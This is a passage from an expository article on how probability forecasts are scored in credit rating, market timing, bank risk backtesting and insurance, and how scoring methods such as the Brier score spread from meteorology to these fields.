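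*Validation of Default Probabilities* proposes new tests for banks and cites Cooke's 1906 paper and Brier's 1950 paper as evidence that weather forecasters already had established methods. It then explains why default probabilities are harder to check than rain probabilities, starting with the fact that weather forecasts are issued every day.

### Moody's against Standard & Poor's

Rating agencies publish letter grades, which researchers have to convert into probabilities before scoring them. *Comparing the accuracy of default predictions in the rating industry* (Krämer and Güttler, 2003) did this for 1,927 borrowers that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated at the end of 1998. By the end of 2002, 209 of them had defaulted. Krämer and Güttler took their methods from mathematical statistics and noted that researchers had so far applied them mostly to forecasts of rain.

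Krämer and Güttler used each agency's historical four-year default rates as its forecasts. Moody's did better, with a Brier score of 0.0684 against S&P's 0.0735. A constant forecast of 10.8%, the sample's default rate, would have scored 0.0967, so Moody's improved on it by about 29% and S&P by about 24%. Moody's also did better on the ordinary logarithmic score. But when they used the default rates observed in the sample as the forecasts, S&P did slightly better on another proper score, a version of the logarithmic score built around a baseline default probability of 0.1%.

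The ranking can change because Moody's warned of more of the eventual defaults but also raised more false alarms. It had put 78% of the eventual defaulters in its B and C grades, compared with 69% for S&P, and 12.5% of the survivors, compared with 10%. A later version of the paper, *On Comparing the Accuracy of Default Predictions in the Rating Industry* (2008), repeats the conclusion that the agencies' relative performance depends on how one compares them.

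Even the Brier scores do not clearly show which agency forecast defaults better. The usual test gives a statistic of 3.78, which would normally be strong evidence for Moody's. But the test assumes that defaults are independent, and 128 of the 209 occurred in 2001 and 2002, when the American economy was weak. Krämer and Güttler therefore declined to rely on the test and called for data from other four-year periods.

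### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram shows whether a ranking of forecasters depends on the choice of score. It plots users' average loss from each forecaster's probabilities at every threshold. Schervish showed that proper scores are weighted sums of these losses, so a forecaster whose curve is never above another's is at least as good on every proper score. If the curves cross, some scores will favour one forecaster and some the other. Werner Ehm and colleagues introduced the diagrams in 2016 and named them after Allan Murphy, who had studied the value of weather forecasts to users with different costs.

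Krämer and Güttler's counts are enough to calculate points on such a diagram. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above a threshold *t*. The lender's loss is *t* for each good borrower refused and 1 − *t* for each defaulter accepted. With the agencies' historical default rates as the forecasts, the losses per 1,000 borrowers are:

| Lender's threshold | Moody's | S&P |
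|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 18.9 |
| 10% | 33.1 | 27.9 |
| 20% | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| 40% | 52.7 | 60.6 |

The curves cross several times. At a threshold of 10%, a lender who relied on Moody's would have accepted borrowers rated Ba, whose historical default rate was 8.8%. A lender who relied on S&P would have refused borrowers in the equivalent grade, BB, because their rate was 11.7%. In this sample, 15% of the Ba borrowers and 19% of the BB borrowers defaulted, so refusing was the better choice. Moody's has the better Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, because it did better over most of the range.

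### Calling the direction of the market

An investor who tries to time the market holds shares when they should rise and cash when they should fall. The share of correct calls is a poor measure of this skill, because always predicting the more common outcome can score well. Gilbert made this criticism of Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884. Alpha Architect's *Pitfalls when assessing market timing strategies* (2019) describes a rule that uses monthly changes in consumer prices to decide when to buy American shares. The rule was right in 57% of months from 1960 to 2018, while a fair coin never did better than 56% in 1,000 simulations. But the market rose in 62% of months, so an investor who always predicted a rise would have been right more often than the rule.

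Economists commonly use a test that Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published in 1992. It starts from four counts:

| Forecast | Market rose | Market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | *a* | *b* |
| Fall | *c* | *d* |

Let *n* be the number of months, *r* the share in which the market rose, and *f* the share in which the investor predicted a rise. If the forecasts were unrelated to the market, a share *fr* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) of them would be correct by luck. The test subtracts this share from the actual share of correct forecasts, (*a* + *d*)/*n*.

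Meteorologists would instead calculate the Kuipers score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate and has the same formula as Peirce's measure of 1884:

*K* = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*) = (*ad* − *bc*)/((*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Writing the first difference in terms of the four counts gives 2(*ad* − *bc*)/*n*². Since (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*) equals *n*²*r*(1 − *r*), the difference is

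(*a* + *d*)/*n* − [*fr* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)] = 2*r*(1 − *r*)*K*

The economists' excess of correct calls is therefore the Kuipers score multiplied by a number that depends only on how often the market rose. Dividing by the standard error gives the test statistic, which in large samples is

*K* × √(*nr*(1 − *r*)/(*f*(1 − *f*)))

Consumer prices rose in 88% of the months in Alpha Architect's example. If the rule bought shares in each of those months, it would have been right in 59% of all months by chance alone. Its Kuipers score is about −0.045 and the test statistic about −1.8, so the rule did slightly worse than guessing, but the difference is not statistically significant.

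*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, by Granger and Pesaran (working paper 1999, journal article 2000), established the link between the Kuipers score and market timing tests. Finance theorists had already shown in 1981 that a market timer's forecasts have value only if the share of rises they predict correctly and the share of falls they predict correctly add up to more than 1. The second share is 1 minus the false alarm rate, so this condition is equivalent to a positive Kuipers score.

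### Judging a forecast by the decision

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), Clive Granger and Pesaran proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the person who acts on them. Three years later, they observed that meteorologists still used this idea, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. Their simple case has two states of the world and two possible actions, like the cost–loss model.

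For the market timer, suppose shares gain *G* more than cash in an average rising month and lose *L* relative to cash in an average falling one. With hit rate *H* and false alarm rate *F*, the timer's average monthly gain over cash is

*rHG* − (1 − *r*)*FL*

If *rG* equals (1 − *r*)*L*, meaning that holding shares all the time would earn no more than cash, this becomes *rG* × *K*, and the timer's profit is exactly proportional to the Kuipers score. Shares have usually earned more than cash, so missing a rise costs more than the score implies.

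Suppose the market rises in 62% of months, *G* is 3% and *L* is 3.5%. An investor who always holds shares earns 0.53% a month more than cash. A timer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 50% has a Kuipers score of 0.2 and earns 0.64% more than cash. If each month's call is independent of the last, the timer switches between shares and cash in 47% of months. A cost of about 0.23% per switch would cancel the timer's advantage.

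Granger and Pesaran applied their approach to stock market predictability and examined when investors could profit from it after trading costs. In a related study of British shares from 1970 to 1992, *A Recursive Modelling Approach to Predicting UK Stock Returns*, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated an investor who searches for a forecasting model as the data arrive. They found that returns were predictable enough for investors to have improved their balance of risk and return. However, the period included the extreme swings of 1974 and 1975, which may not recur.

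Decision-based evaluation also fits the theory of proper scores. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general construction in which the evaluator takes the action that would be best if the forecast were correct, then scores the forecast by the resulting loss. This score is always proper, because forecasters cannot lower their expected loss by misstating a probability. It need not be strictly proper. If the only decision is whether to hold shares, forecasts of 70% and 90% may lead to the same action and get the same score.

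The old mistake is still common enough to need correcting. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) tests versions of the forecasting model TimesFM on share prices. Its main measure is the share of correct calls minus the share that a constant forecast of "up" would have got right. By this measure, the timer in the example is only 0.4 percentage points better than the constant forecast. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of rises called correctly and the share of falls called correctly. This equals (1 + *K*)/2, where *K* is the Kuipers score. For the timer it is 60%, against 50% for any constant forecast.

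### Value at risk and its breaches

Value at risk is the loss that a bank should exceed with only a stated probability. If a bank's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $10 million, its 99% value at risk is $23.3 million, and it should lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Bankers call such a day, when the PIT of the loss is above 0.99, a breach.

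Under rules that the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, supervisors count a bank's breaches over about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 2.5 on average. Up to four breaches put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, where its capital requirement rises with the count, and ten or more in a red zone. A correct model has about an 11% chance of landing outside the green zone. If a model understates the risk, so that breaches happen on 2% of days instead of 1%, it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

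The count is a reliability check at a single probability, and bank supervisors devised it without meteorology. In the late 1990s Jose Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a method from meteorology. A bank would use its model to forecast the probability of a specified event, such as a loss above some amount, and the supervisor would calculate the Brier score of these forecasts.

A count of breaches also doesn't show when they happened. Four breaches in one week count the same as four spread over the year, but four in one week suggest that the model reacted too slowly when markets became turbulent. In 2005 the Basel Committee's experts saw no strong evidence that market observations depended on one another over time. That view was optimistic, because large price movements tend to come in runs, and a model that passes in a calm year may fail the next year.

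### A risk measure without a score

Value at risk does not measure how bad a breach might be. Two desks can both have a 1% chance of losing more than $23 million, even if one typically loses $27 million when that happens and the other loses $200 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, reflects this difference. For the bank with the bell curve, the average over the worst 2.5% of days is $23.4 million, almost the same as its 99% value at risk. For a portfolio with rarer but larger losses, expected shortfall can be much higher.

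In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function gives the best expected score only to forecasters who report its true value. A scoring function for single-number forecasts is consistent for a quantity if reporting the true value earns the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean. Value at risk is a quantile, so the penalty that Pohle applied to quantiles of the Bank of England's forecasts is consistent for it.

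An example shows why no score for expected shortfall alone can always favor the correct value. Desk A is certain to lose $10 million, while desk B has a 1.25% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, is $10 million for both. Suppose a coin toss decides which desk's position the bank will hold. The worst 2.5% of cases then consist of 0.625% with a loss of $20 million and 1.875% with a loss of $10 million, so the expected shortfall is $12.5 million. If a score always favored the correct value, a report of $10 million would have the best expected score for both desks. The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the two desks' expected scores, so $10 million would be best there too, although the correct value is $12.5 million.

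The result caused alarm because the Basel Committee proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. Some risk managers concluded that banks could not backtest the new measure.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that a consistent score is necessary for comparing models, but not for testing one. In one of their tests, the supervisor adds up the losses on breach days and divides by the total that the bank's forecasts imply. Over 250 days, the bank with the bell curve should have about six breaches of its 97.5% value at risk, with losses totaling about $146 million. If the actual total is $224 million, the ratio is 1.5. This is not strong evidence against the bank's model, because even with independent days, a correct model would produce a ratio above about 1.7 in one year out of 20. With only about six breaches a year, the test can reveal only serious faults.

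Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel restored the possibility of comparison in 2016. They proved that value at risk and expected shortfall have consistent scores if the bank reports both. For a reported value at risk *v*, an expected shortfall *e* and an actual loss *y*, one such score at the 97.5% level is

[*v* + max(*y* − *v*, 0)/0.025]/*e* + ln *e*

The part in square brackets has its lowest expected value, the true expected shortfall *E*, when *v* is the true value at risk. The rest of the score then averages *E*/*e* + ln *e*, which is lowest when *e* equals *E*. The coin toss no longer causes a contradiction, because the two desks have different values at risk ($10 million for A and zero for B) and no single report is right for both.

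Many other scores are consistent for the pair, and they can rank two imperfect models differently. Analysts can use Murphy diagrams here too, because statisticians have derived the elementary scores for value at risk alone and for the pair.

### The present Basel rule

Under the Basel standard of 2016, revised in 2019, banks that use their own models calculate capital from expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, but supervisors still backtest the models by counting breaches of one-day value at risk. For the bank as a whole, they use the number of breaches at the 99% level to place the model in the old green, yellow or red zone. A trading desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 breaches at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% in 12 months, about five times the number expected at each level.

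Banks compare their value-at-risk forecasts both with actual results and with the results they would have had if their positions had not changed during the day. The second comparison excludes the effect of trades made that day, such as a sale that avoided a loss. But the value at risk in a desk's backtest reflects the previous 12 months of market data, whereas the expected shortfall that determines capital has to reflect a period of severe stress. Few breaches therefore show that a desk's model coped with the past year's markets, but they don't test its estimate of losses in a crisis.

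## Insurance pricing and catastrophe models

Actuaries estimate the chance and cost of insured losses, often from very few examples. In *Help from Weather Forecasters* (2013), Joseph Lo, the head of actuarial research and development at the insurer Aspen, suggested that actuaries check their estimates with meteorologists' methods. Lo had found those methods in Lahiri and Wang's study of recession forecasts. He tried them on reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover part of their own losses.

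### A test on 220 layers

Reinsurers often sell cover in layers, each covering only the part of a loss between two amounts. Under a layer from $5 million to $10 million, for example, the reinsurer pays $3 million towards an $8 million fire loss and nothing towards a $4 million one.

Few fires reach such a layer, so its past claims are a poor basis for pricing it. Many reinsurers instead use an exposure curve, which shows the share of total losses that would remain if each loss were capped at a given fraction of the property's value. Suppose an insurer covers factories worth $20 million each and expects two fires a year, costing $2.5 million in all. If 70% of this cost comes from the first $5 million of each fire and 85% from the first $10 million, the layer between $5 million and $10 million accounts for 15%, or $375,000 a year. The curve's slope shows how often fires reach the layer. If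 the curve is one-twentieth as steep at $5 million as at zero, one fire in 20 costs more than $5 million, and the reinsurer has about a 10% chance of paying a claim on the layer in a given year.

Lo checked probabilities of this kind for 220 layers, using industry data that he had altered to protect confidentiality. Losses reached 34 of the layers, or 15.5%, so a constant forecast of 15.5% would have had a Brier score of 13.1%. Two popular exposure curves scored 11.0% and 11.8%.

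Lo compared the two curves with the Diebold–Mariano test, got a statistic of −1.0 and concluded that the difference was not significant. But his formula mistakenly multiplies the variance by 2π. That factor appears in Diebold and Mariano's paper, where another term cancels it. Without the extra factor, the statistic is about −2.6, which would normally be good evidence for the first curve. But the test assumes that the layers are independent, and a single storm can cause losses in many of them.

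He also tested the calibration of the first curve, comparing the number of layers with losses in each group with the number expected from the middle of the group's range:

| Forecast chance of a loss | Layers | Layers with losses | Expected | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11% | 153 | 7 | 8.4 | 5% |
| 11–19.8% | 22 | 7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 19.8–23% | 11 | 7 | 2.4 | 64% |
| 23–52.5% | 25 | 7 | 9.4 | 28% |
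| 52.5–100% | 9 | 6 | 6.9 | 67% |

The curve failed the test, since differences this large would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. Lo thought an actuary should concentrate on the range from 11% to 23%, where losses were much more common than forecast. However, every group contains six or seven layers with losses, so he probably set the group boundaries after seeing the outcomes. The test assumes he set them beforehand. In the three middle groups combined, 21 layers had losses when about 15 were expected, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

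In Murphy's decomposition, the uncertainty is 13.1%, miscalibration adds 1.3 percentage points and resolution removes 3.5. Resolution is about 27% of the uncertainty, close to the share for economists' forecasts of falling output one quarter ahead. But the 11 layers in the third group account for a third of the resolution and two-thirds of the miscalibration, so both figures would have changed noticeably if a few losses had been different.

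Resolution has direct commercial value. A reinsurer that assigned every layer a 15.5% chance of a loss would be well calibrated, but it would attract the riskiest layers and lose the safest ones to competitors.

Lo presented the study as a demonstration and warned readers not to infer from it how Aspen built its models. He also suggested scoring people's forecasts. For example, a claims handler could state the chance that a particular claim will double in cost, and the insurer could later check a series of such statements.

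### Which score suits an insurer

In his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Extreme Insurance and the Dynamics of Risk* (2016), Trevor Maynard compared the logarithmic score with several others. Maynard worked at Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, and Lloyd's funded the first part of his research.

In his first experiment, Maynard drew 128 observations from a known distribution and used each score to choose among forecasts that differed only in how much they smoothed that distribution. The logarithmic score came closer than the CRPS to the right amount of smoothing in 54 of 70 trials. It also did better than a version of the Brier score for densities in 44 trials, did worse in 24 and tied in two.

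Insurers often have only a few years of relevant data, so the second experiment used between one and 128 observations. These were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the candidate forecasts had standard deviations of 0.71, 1 and 1.41. With more than two observations, the logarithmic score identified the correct forecast more often than any other score, but it needed 32 observations to identify it more than 80% of the time.

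Both experiments favour the logarithmic score by design. Choosing the forecast with the best average logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. This method uses data very efficiently when one of the candidate forecasts is exactly right, but insurers can't expect to have such a forecast.

Maynard's third experiment measured how many observations different scores needed to detect a wrong forecast. Which score was fastest depended on the true distribution. When outcomes came from a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithmic score needed 58 observations and three other scores needed 72. With a different true distribution, the logarithmic score needed 344 and the others needed 110.

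He therefore recommended using several proper scores, always including the logarithmic one. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event that the forecaster called impossible happens. He saw this as an advantage, because an insurer that is certain of winning a court case will set aside no money for losing it. Such errors barely change the Brier score when the event is rare.

Maynard agreed with Du that the CRPS can reward a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened, and he advised insurers not to use it. An insurer that cares about the size of its errors in dollars could reasonably disagree. Maynard's case against a score based on mean squared error is stronger, because that score is not proper and always favoured the narrowest forecast. An insurer that used it to choose a model would tend to hold too little capital.

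LSE researchers also worked on this question with Lloyd's and other industry representatives. LSE's *Estimate insurance risks* describes their project, Evaluating Probability Skill Scores for the Insurance Sector (EPSIS), which aimed to recommend the most suitable scores and used a short quiz to collect insurers' views. The project's aim suggests that insurers had not settled on a score.

### Pricing with a hurricane forecast

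A forecast can score well and still not help an insurer. Maynard explored this with a simple model of American hurricanes. In the model, an average of seven hurricanes form each year, 24% of them reach land, and a quarter of those hit a city. The insured loss ranges from $1 billion for the weakest hurricane to $130 billion for the strongest, and averages $5.4 billion a year.

The insurer in the model charges the average loss plus 30% of the standard deviation, which comes to $10.9 billion. Maynard then gave it forecasts of increasing quality, which it could use to change either its prices or the amount of business it took on:

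| What the insurer knows | What it changes | Effect on average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the season will be quiet, normal or active | Amount of business | +2.7% |
| Whether the storms reaching land could do low, medium or high damage | Amount of business | +7.9% |
| The exact number of hurricanes | Price | about −3% |
| The exact number that reach land | Price | about −16% |

Perfect knowledge reduced profits because the pricing formula includes an extra charge that depends on how uncertain the year's losses are. A better forecast lowers this charge, so customers pay less. The charge rises roughly with the square root of the number of storms. If two storms reach land every year, it is proportional to √2, or about 1.41. If the number instead alternates between zero and four, and the insurer knows each year's number in advance, the charge alternates between 0 and 2 on the same scale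 and averages 1.

The forecasts still benefited customers, who paid less on average. An insurer could keep some of the benefit by setting a minimum price, but competitors might undercut it. Maynard avoided this problem by assuming that all insurers changed their prices in the same way.

Maynard ran another experiment on an artificial weather index whose payouts the forecasts predicted well, and found a pricing method that benefited both the insurer and its customers. Prices were 10% lower on average, profits were 16% higher, and the insurer became insolvent one-fifth as often.

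Maynard also used the hurricane model to show that an underwriter's results are weak evidence of skill, dividing the simulated years into 819 careers of 40 years each. An underwriter who charged the correct price had a 44% chance of earning the target return over a career, compared with 33% for one who always charged 10% too little.

This work supported *Forecasting risk* (2011), a joint report by Lloyd's and the UK Met Office on the value of long-range forecasts to insurers. Lloyd's had consulted underwriters, scientists and modellers the year before. According to Maynard, several of them were nervous about being the first to use seasonal forecasts, since a failed forecast could damage their company's reputation. The report suggested that insurers learn to measure forecast skill.

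There is little evidence that insurers routinely use seasonal hurricane forecasts to set prices. Maynard found few publications on the subject and knew of no such use from his own work, though he thought some companies might do it without saying so. One obstacle is that many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 July, and the reinsurer SCOR considered the forecasts to have little skill before then.

### From simulated storms to a loss curve

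Insurers rely on catastrophe models for rare disasters. The modeller creates a large sample of hypothetical events, estimates how intense each would be at every insured location, converts that intensity into damage, and applies the policy terms (Karen Clark & Company, 2009). For example, if a simulated storm brings winds that typically destroy 15% of the value of a certain type of house, a $400,000 house of that type suffers $60,000 of damage. If the owner has to pay the first $10,000, the insurer pays $50,000.

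Adding up the payments for each simulated year gives a loss curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. With 10,000 simulated years, for example, the 50th largest total estimates the "1 in 200 year" loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. This point on the curve is important because European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability.

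Running more simulations makes the curve smoother but does not correct a wrong assumption about how often storms occur or how much damage they do. Real losses accumulate too slowly to reveal such an error quickly. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the "1 in 200" loss is 1% a year, twice the stated figure. Even if conditions stayed the same, a supervisor would need about 1,800 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a standard test. Combining the records of many insurers does not help much, because the same hurricane hits them all.

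The broker WTW says that societies and the climate are changing, so past losses may not represent even today's risk. It also argues that a good fit to past data is not enough, since other plausible models might fit equally well but make different predictions. WTW has begun a research project with the London Mathematical Laboratory on how to evaluate catastrophe models.

Modellers sometimes check one model against another. In the slides for *Modelling insurance markets*, Maynard (2011) noted that his simple model put the annual chance of a $40 billion loss, about the size of Hurricane Katrina's, at 3.3%, close to the 3% from the modelling company AIR Worldwide. Such agreement is reassuring, but both models draw on much the same history of hurricanes, so they could share errors.

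When models disagree, the insurer must decide how much the disagreement should affect the price. Suppose one model gives a $100 million loss a 0.5% chance and another gives it 1%. Averaging them yields an expected loss of $750,000, the same as if both models had given 0.75%. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, objects that the usual pricing methods leave out this kind of uncertainty.

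### The five-year hurricane rates

Some claims in a catastrophe model are easier to check. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, and in 2006 the three main modelling companies, AIR, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), began offering estimates of risk over roughly the next five years. Older models used average hurricane rates over a century or more.

Karen Clark, who developed the first hurricane catastrophe model, described the new methods in *Risk Management* (2009). AIR based its estimate on a forecast of sea temperatures, while RMS consulted a panel of hurricane experts. All three companies initially raised expected losses by 35% to 40%. AIR reduced its increase to 16% in 2007, when it replaced its forecast of sea temperatures with an average for warm years. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter reported in a presentation that RMS still offered the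 long-term rates but recommended the new ones for decisions about risk.

Clark compared the results with the long-term average. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives her figures for the full five years.

| | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes, 2006–08 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| Hurricanes reaching the US, 2006–08 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
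| Insured losses, 2006–08 | $30bn | $37.2bn | $40.8bn | $42bn | $13.3bn |
| Insured losses, 2006–10 | $50bn | $60.4bn | $68.2bn | $67.2bn | $15.2bn |

The companies did not publish predicted numbers of hurricanes. Clark calculated them by applying each company's increase in losses to the average number of storms. This method exaggerates the predictions if part of the increase came from stronger storms.

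The companies replied that five years was too short a period to test their models. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quotes RMS as saying that its model estimated an average rate and did not predict how many hurricanes would strike in any particular five-year period. EQECAT objected to the starting date. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, slightly more than the models' estimate of $12–13 billion.

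EQECAT's longer period is a poor test because the losses of 2004 and 2005 were the reason for the new models. The general objection is stronger, at least for losses. In Maynard's simple model, the chance of losing no more than $15 billion in five years is about 53% at the average rate, and still about 38% if hurricanes hit cities 40% more often. Losses that low are therefore only 1.4 times as likely at the average rate as at the higher one. The losses were also far below the long-term average, so they do not show that the older models were accurate.

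The number of storms is more informative. No hurricane reached the US coast in 2009 or 2010, so the total for the five years was four. If storms arrive independently, a total of four is about eight times as likely at the average rate of 1.7 a year as at a rate 40% higher, and about three times as likely as at a rate 25% higher. This is moderate evidence against the higher rates, but a few more storms would have reversed it.

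Clark also argued that nobody had shown that five-year forecasts of hurricane losses had any skill, an objection that did not depend on the outcome. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) quotes her company's view that the forecasts lacked "sufficient credibility" for setting prices or solvency standards. By mid-2009 the Florida commission that reviews catastrophe models had not accepted any company's near-term model, and RMS had withdrawn the one it submitted.

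Unlike seasonal forecasts, these rates entered routine use. Maynard reports that insurers use catastrophe models to set prices and capital, and that many of them would not recognise that they are therefore using forecasts. RMS later replaced its expert panel with a combination of forecasting models. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) show nine of these models. Some directly estimate how many storms reach land, while others start from the number in the whole Atlantic. According to Maynard, RMS weighted the models by how well they would have predicted past hurricanes. This is a form of verification in commercial use, though it can overstate the skill of a model whose designers already knew what had happened.

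### Everyday premiums

Motor and home insurers see thousands of claims a year, which gives them far more data than catastrophe modellers have. They can therefore check whether a pricing model is auto-calibrated, meaning that the average claim among customers with the same predicted cost equals that prediction. This is the same property as reliability in rain forecasts, but for amounts of money instead of probabilities.

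An insurer needs accurate cost predictions for each group of customers as well as in total. Suppose it predicts an average annual cost of $200 per driver for a group of 10,000 and $600 per driver for a group of 5,000, and charges those amounts before adding expenses. The actual average costs are $250 and $500. Predicted and actual costs both total $5 million, but the second group is subsidizing the first. If the second group leaves for a competitor whose price is closer to their actual cost, the insurer loses $500,000 a year on the drivers who remain.

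In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and users of machine learning, Tobias Fissler, Christian Lorentzen and Michael Mayer set out methods for finding such faults. They recommend reliability diagrams, Murphy diagrams, and scoring functions that are consistent for the quantity the insurer wants to predict, usually the average claim.

If predicting the expected cost does not give the best average score, the best-scoring price can be absurd. Suppose 5% of customers each make a $4,000 claim and the rest make none, so the average cost is $200. Predicting $200 for everyone gives an average absolute error of $380, but predicting zero gives an error of only $200. Average absolute error is lowest when the prediction is the median, which is zero here because most customers claim nothing. Average squared error is lowest at the mean, $200.

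Mario Wüthrich and Johanna Ziegel later proposed correcting insurance prices with isotonic regression, the method that Dimitriadis and colleagues used for reliability diagrams. When claims are very noisy, as they usually are, the method merges the price groups into only a few. This makes the prices easier to explain but can hide real differences between customers. These papers propose methods and do not establish how many insurers use them.

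### Paying for better probabilities

Insurers could also pay outside experts for forecasts through a prediction market. Robin Hanson, an economist, designed a market that pays traders according to the logarithmic score. A trader who moves the market's probability of an event from *p* to *q* receives

*b* ln(*q*/*p*) if it happens, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not

Here *b* sets the size of the payments. Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the market gives a 20% chance that three or more hurricanes will strike the United States this year. A trader who raises that probability to 30% gains $405 if three or more strike and loses $134 otherwise. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who cares only about the expected payment, and trades once, does best by moving the market to their own probability.

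Mark Roulston and Kim Kaivanto have proposed prediction markets for climate risks, in which specialists from different fields could combine what they know. The sponsor of such a market knows its largest possible loss in advance, so an insurer could treat that loss as the price of the forecast. A market on the number of hurricanes can pay out at the end of the season, but a market on whether a "1 in 200 year" loss really has a 0.5% chance could not be settled within a human lifetime.

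## How the methods travelled between fields

Statisticians often credit weather forecasters with the methods for judging probability forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery write that atmospheric scientists developed much of the methodology. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give meteorologists the same credit but also mention a separate line of work in econometrics. The history of individual methods is more mixed:

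| Method | Early source | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate minus false alarm rate | Peirce, 1884 | Philosophy and logic |
| Brier score | Brier, 1950 | Meteorology |
| Logarithmic score | Good, 1952 | Statistics |
| ROC curve | Radar research, 1950s | Engineering |
| Ranked probability score | Epstein, 1969 | Meteorology |
| Three-part split of the Brier score | Murphy, 1973 | Meteorology |
| CRPS | Matheson and Winkler, 1976 | Decision analysis |
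| PIT as a check on forecasts | Dawid, 1984 | Statistics |

Only three of these eight began in meteorology, though a list that included the reliability diagram and the rank histogram would favour it more.

Another field could have borrowed a method directly from meteorology, learned it through an intermediary, or invented it independently. Citations help to distinguish these routes but are not conclusive, because an author may cite a work without having learned the method from it, or learn the method from a textbook, a colleague or software without citing the original work. Vocabulary, notation and researchers' careers provide further evidence.

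### Direct borrowing

The best evidence of direct borrowing comes from authors who cite the meteorologists and keep their terms. Galbraith and van Norden did this when they evaluated the Bank of England's fan charts using Murphy's decomposition and Murphy and Winkler's notation. Pohle, who later applied the decomposition to other features of the same forecasts, describes using it "as the meteorologists do". The Basel Committee's experts also named weather forecasting as the origin of the Brier score.

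A name alone is weaker evidence, since people can use it without having read the original. Lahiri (2006) uses the term "Brier's Quadratic Probability Score (QPS)", which combines the meteorologist's name with the economists' term.

Diebold and Rudebusch introduced the score to research on business cycles in 1989. Their wording is consistent with a route through either meteorology or decision analysis. Their abstract mentions "probability-assessment scoring rules" and does not use the meteorologists' word "verification". "Assessment" was a common term in decision analysis, where researchers studied how to obtain probabilities from experts. But the meteorologist Murphy had also used it in 1968, when he and Winkler published *"Good" Probability Assessors* in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*.

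### What an actuary learned from economists

Joseph Lo presented a study of reinsurance, *Help from Weather Forecasters*, to an actuarial colloquium in May 2013. He writes that Lahiri and Wang's paper on falls in US output first interested him in the subject, and that his key reference would be their paper rather than Brier's from 1950. His list of references gives the misleading impression that he learned the method from meteorologists, because six of the eleven works he cites, including Brier's, concern weather forecasting and only two are by economists.

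Lo's formulas also show that he learned the method from economists. He called the score the QPS and used *T* for the number of forecasts, as Lahiri and Wang did for their series of quarters. He kept the letter even though his 220 reinsurance layers were not a time series, and he explained this to his readers. He also doubled the squared errors when he compared two pricing curves, as economists often do, but reported the scores themselves on the ordinary scale.

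Lahiri and Wang took their calibration test from statisticians, one decomposition of the Brier score from Murphy and another from the psychologist J. Frank Yates. Lo passed all three on to actuaries, along with Diebold and Mariano's test from econometrics. He also read some of the meteorologists directly, and thought their doubts in the 1960s about probability forecasts resembled actuaries' doubts about putting probabilities on insured events. He recommended studying the old debates.

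The Brier score probably reached the supervision of banks' trading losses by a similar route. Francis Diebold and Jose Lopez wrote a 1996 handbook chapter on forecast evaluation, which Pohle names as one of the few places in econometrics to cover Murphy's decomposition. RePEc, a database of economic research, lists both that chapter and Lopez's 1995 paper on volatility forecasting among the works that cite Diebold and Rudebusch. Lopez later proposed the Brier score for checking banks' risk models. He may well have learned about it from Diebold, although the score came from meteorology.

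### Independent inventions

Good published the logarithmic score in a 1952 paper on rational decisions. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of a proper score back at least to that paper.

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage came to proper scores from the foundations of probability. They regarded a probability as a person's degree of belief, which a proper score could measure. Savage's main paper on the subject appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006) reports in a Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, that the paper drew on at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti.

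Educational testers had a related problem, since a student who ticks the right answer may have known it or guessed. De Finetti wrote about this in 1965, and a 1966 paper in *Psychometrika* called suitable scores "admissible". *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* cites the *Psychometrika* paper alongside work from the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*, so by then the separate lines of research had met. Statisticians who study estimation call the same property "risk unbiasedness". The different names suggest separate origins but do not prove them, because a field can rename what it borrows, as economists did with the Brier score.

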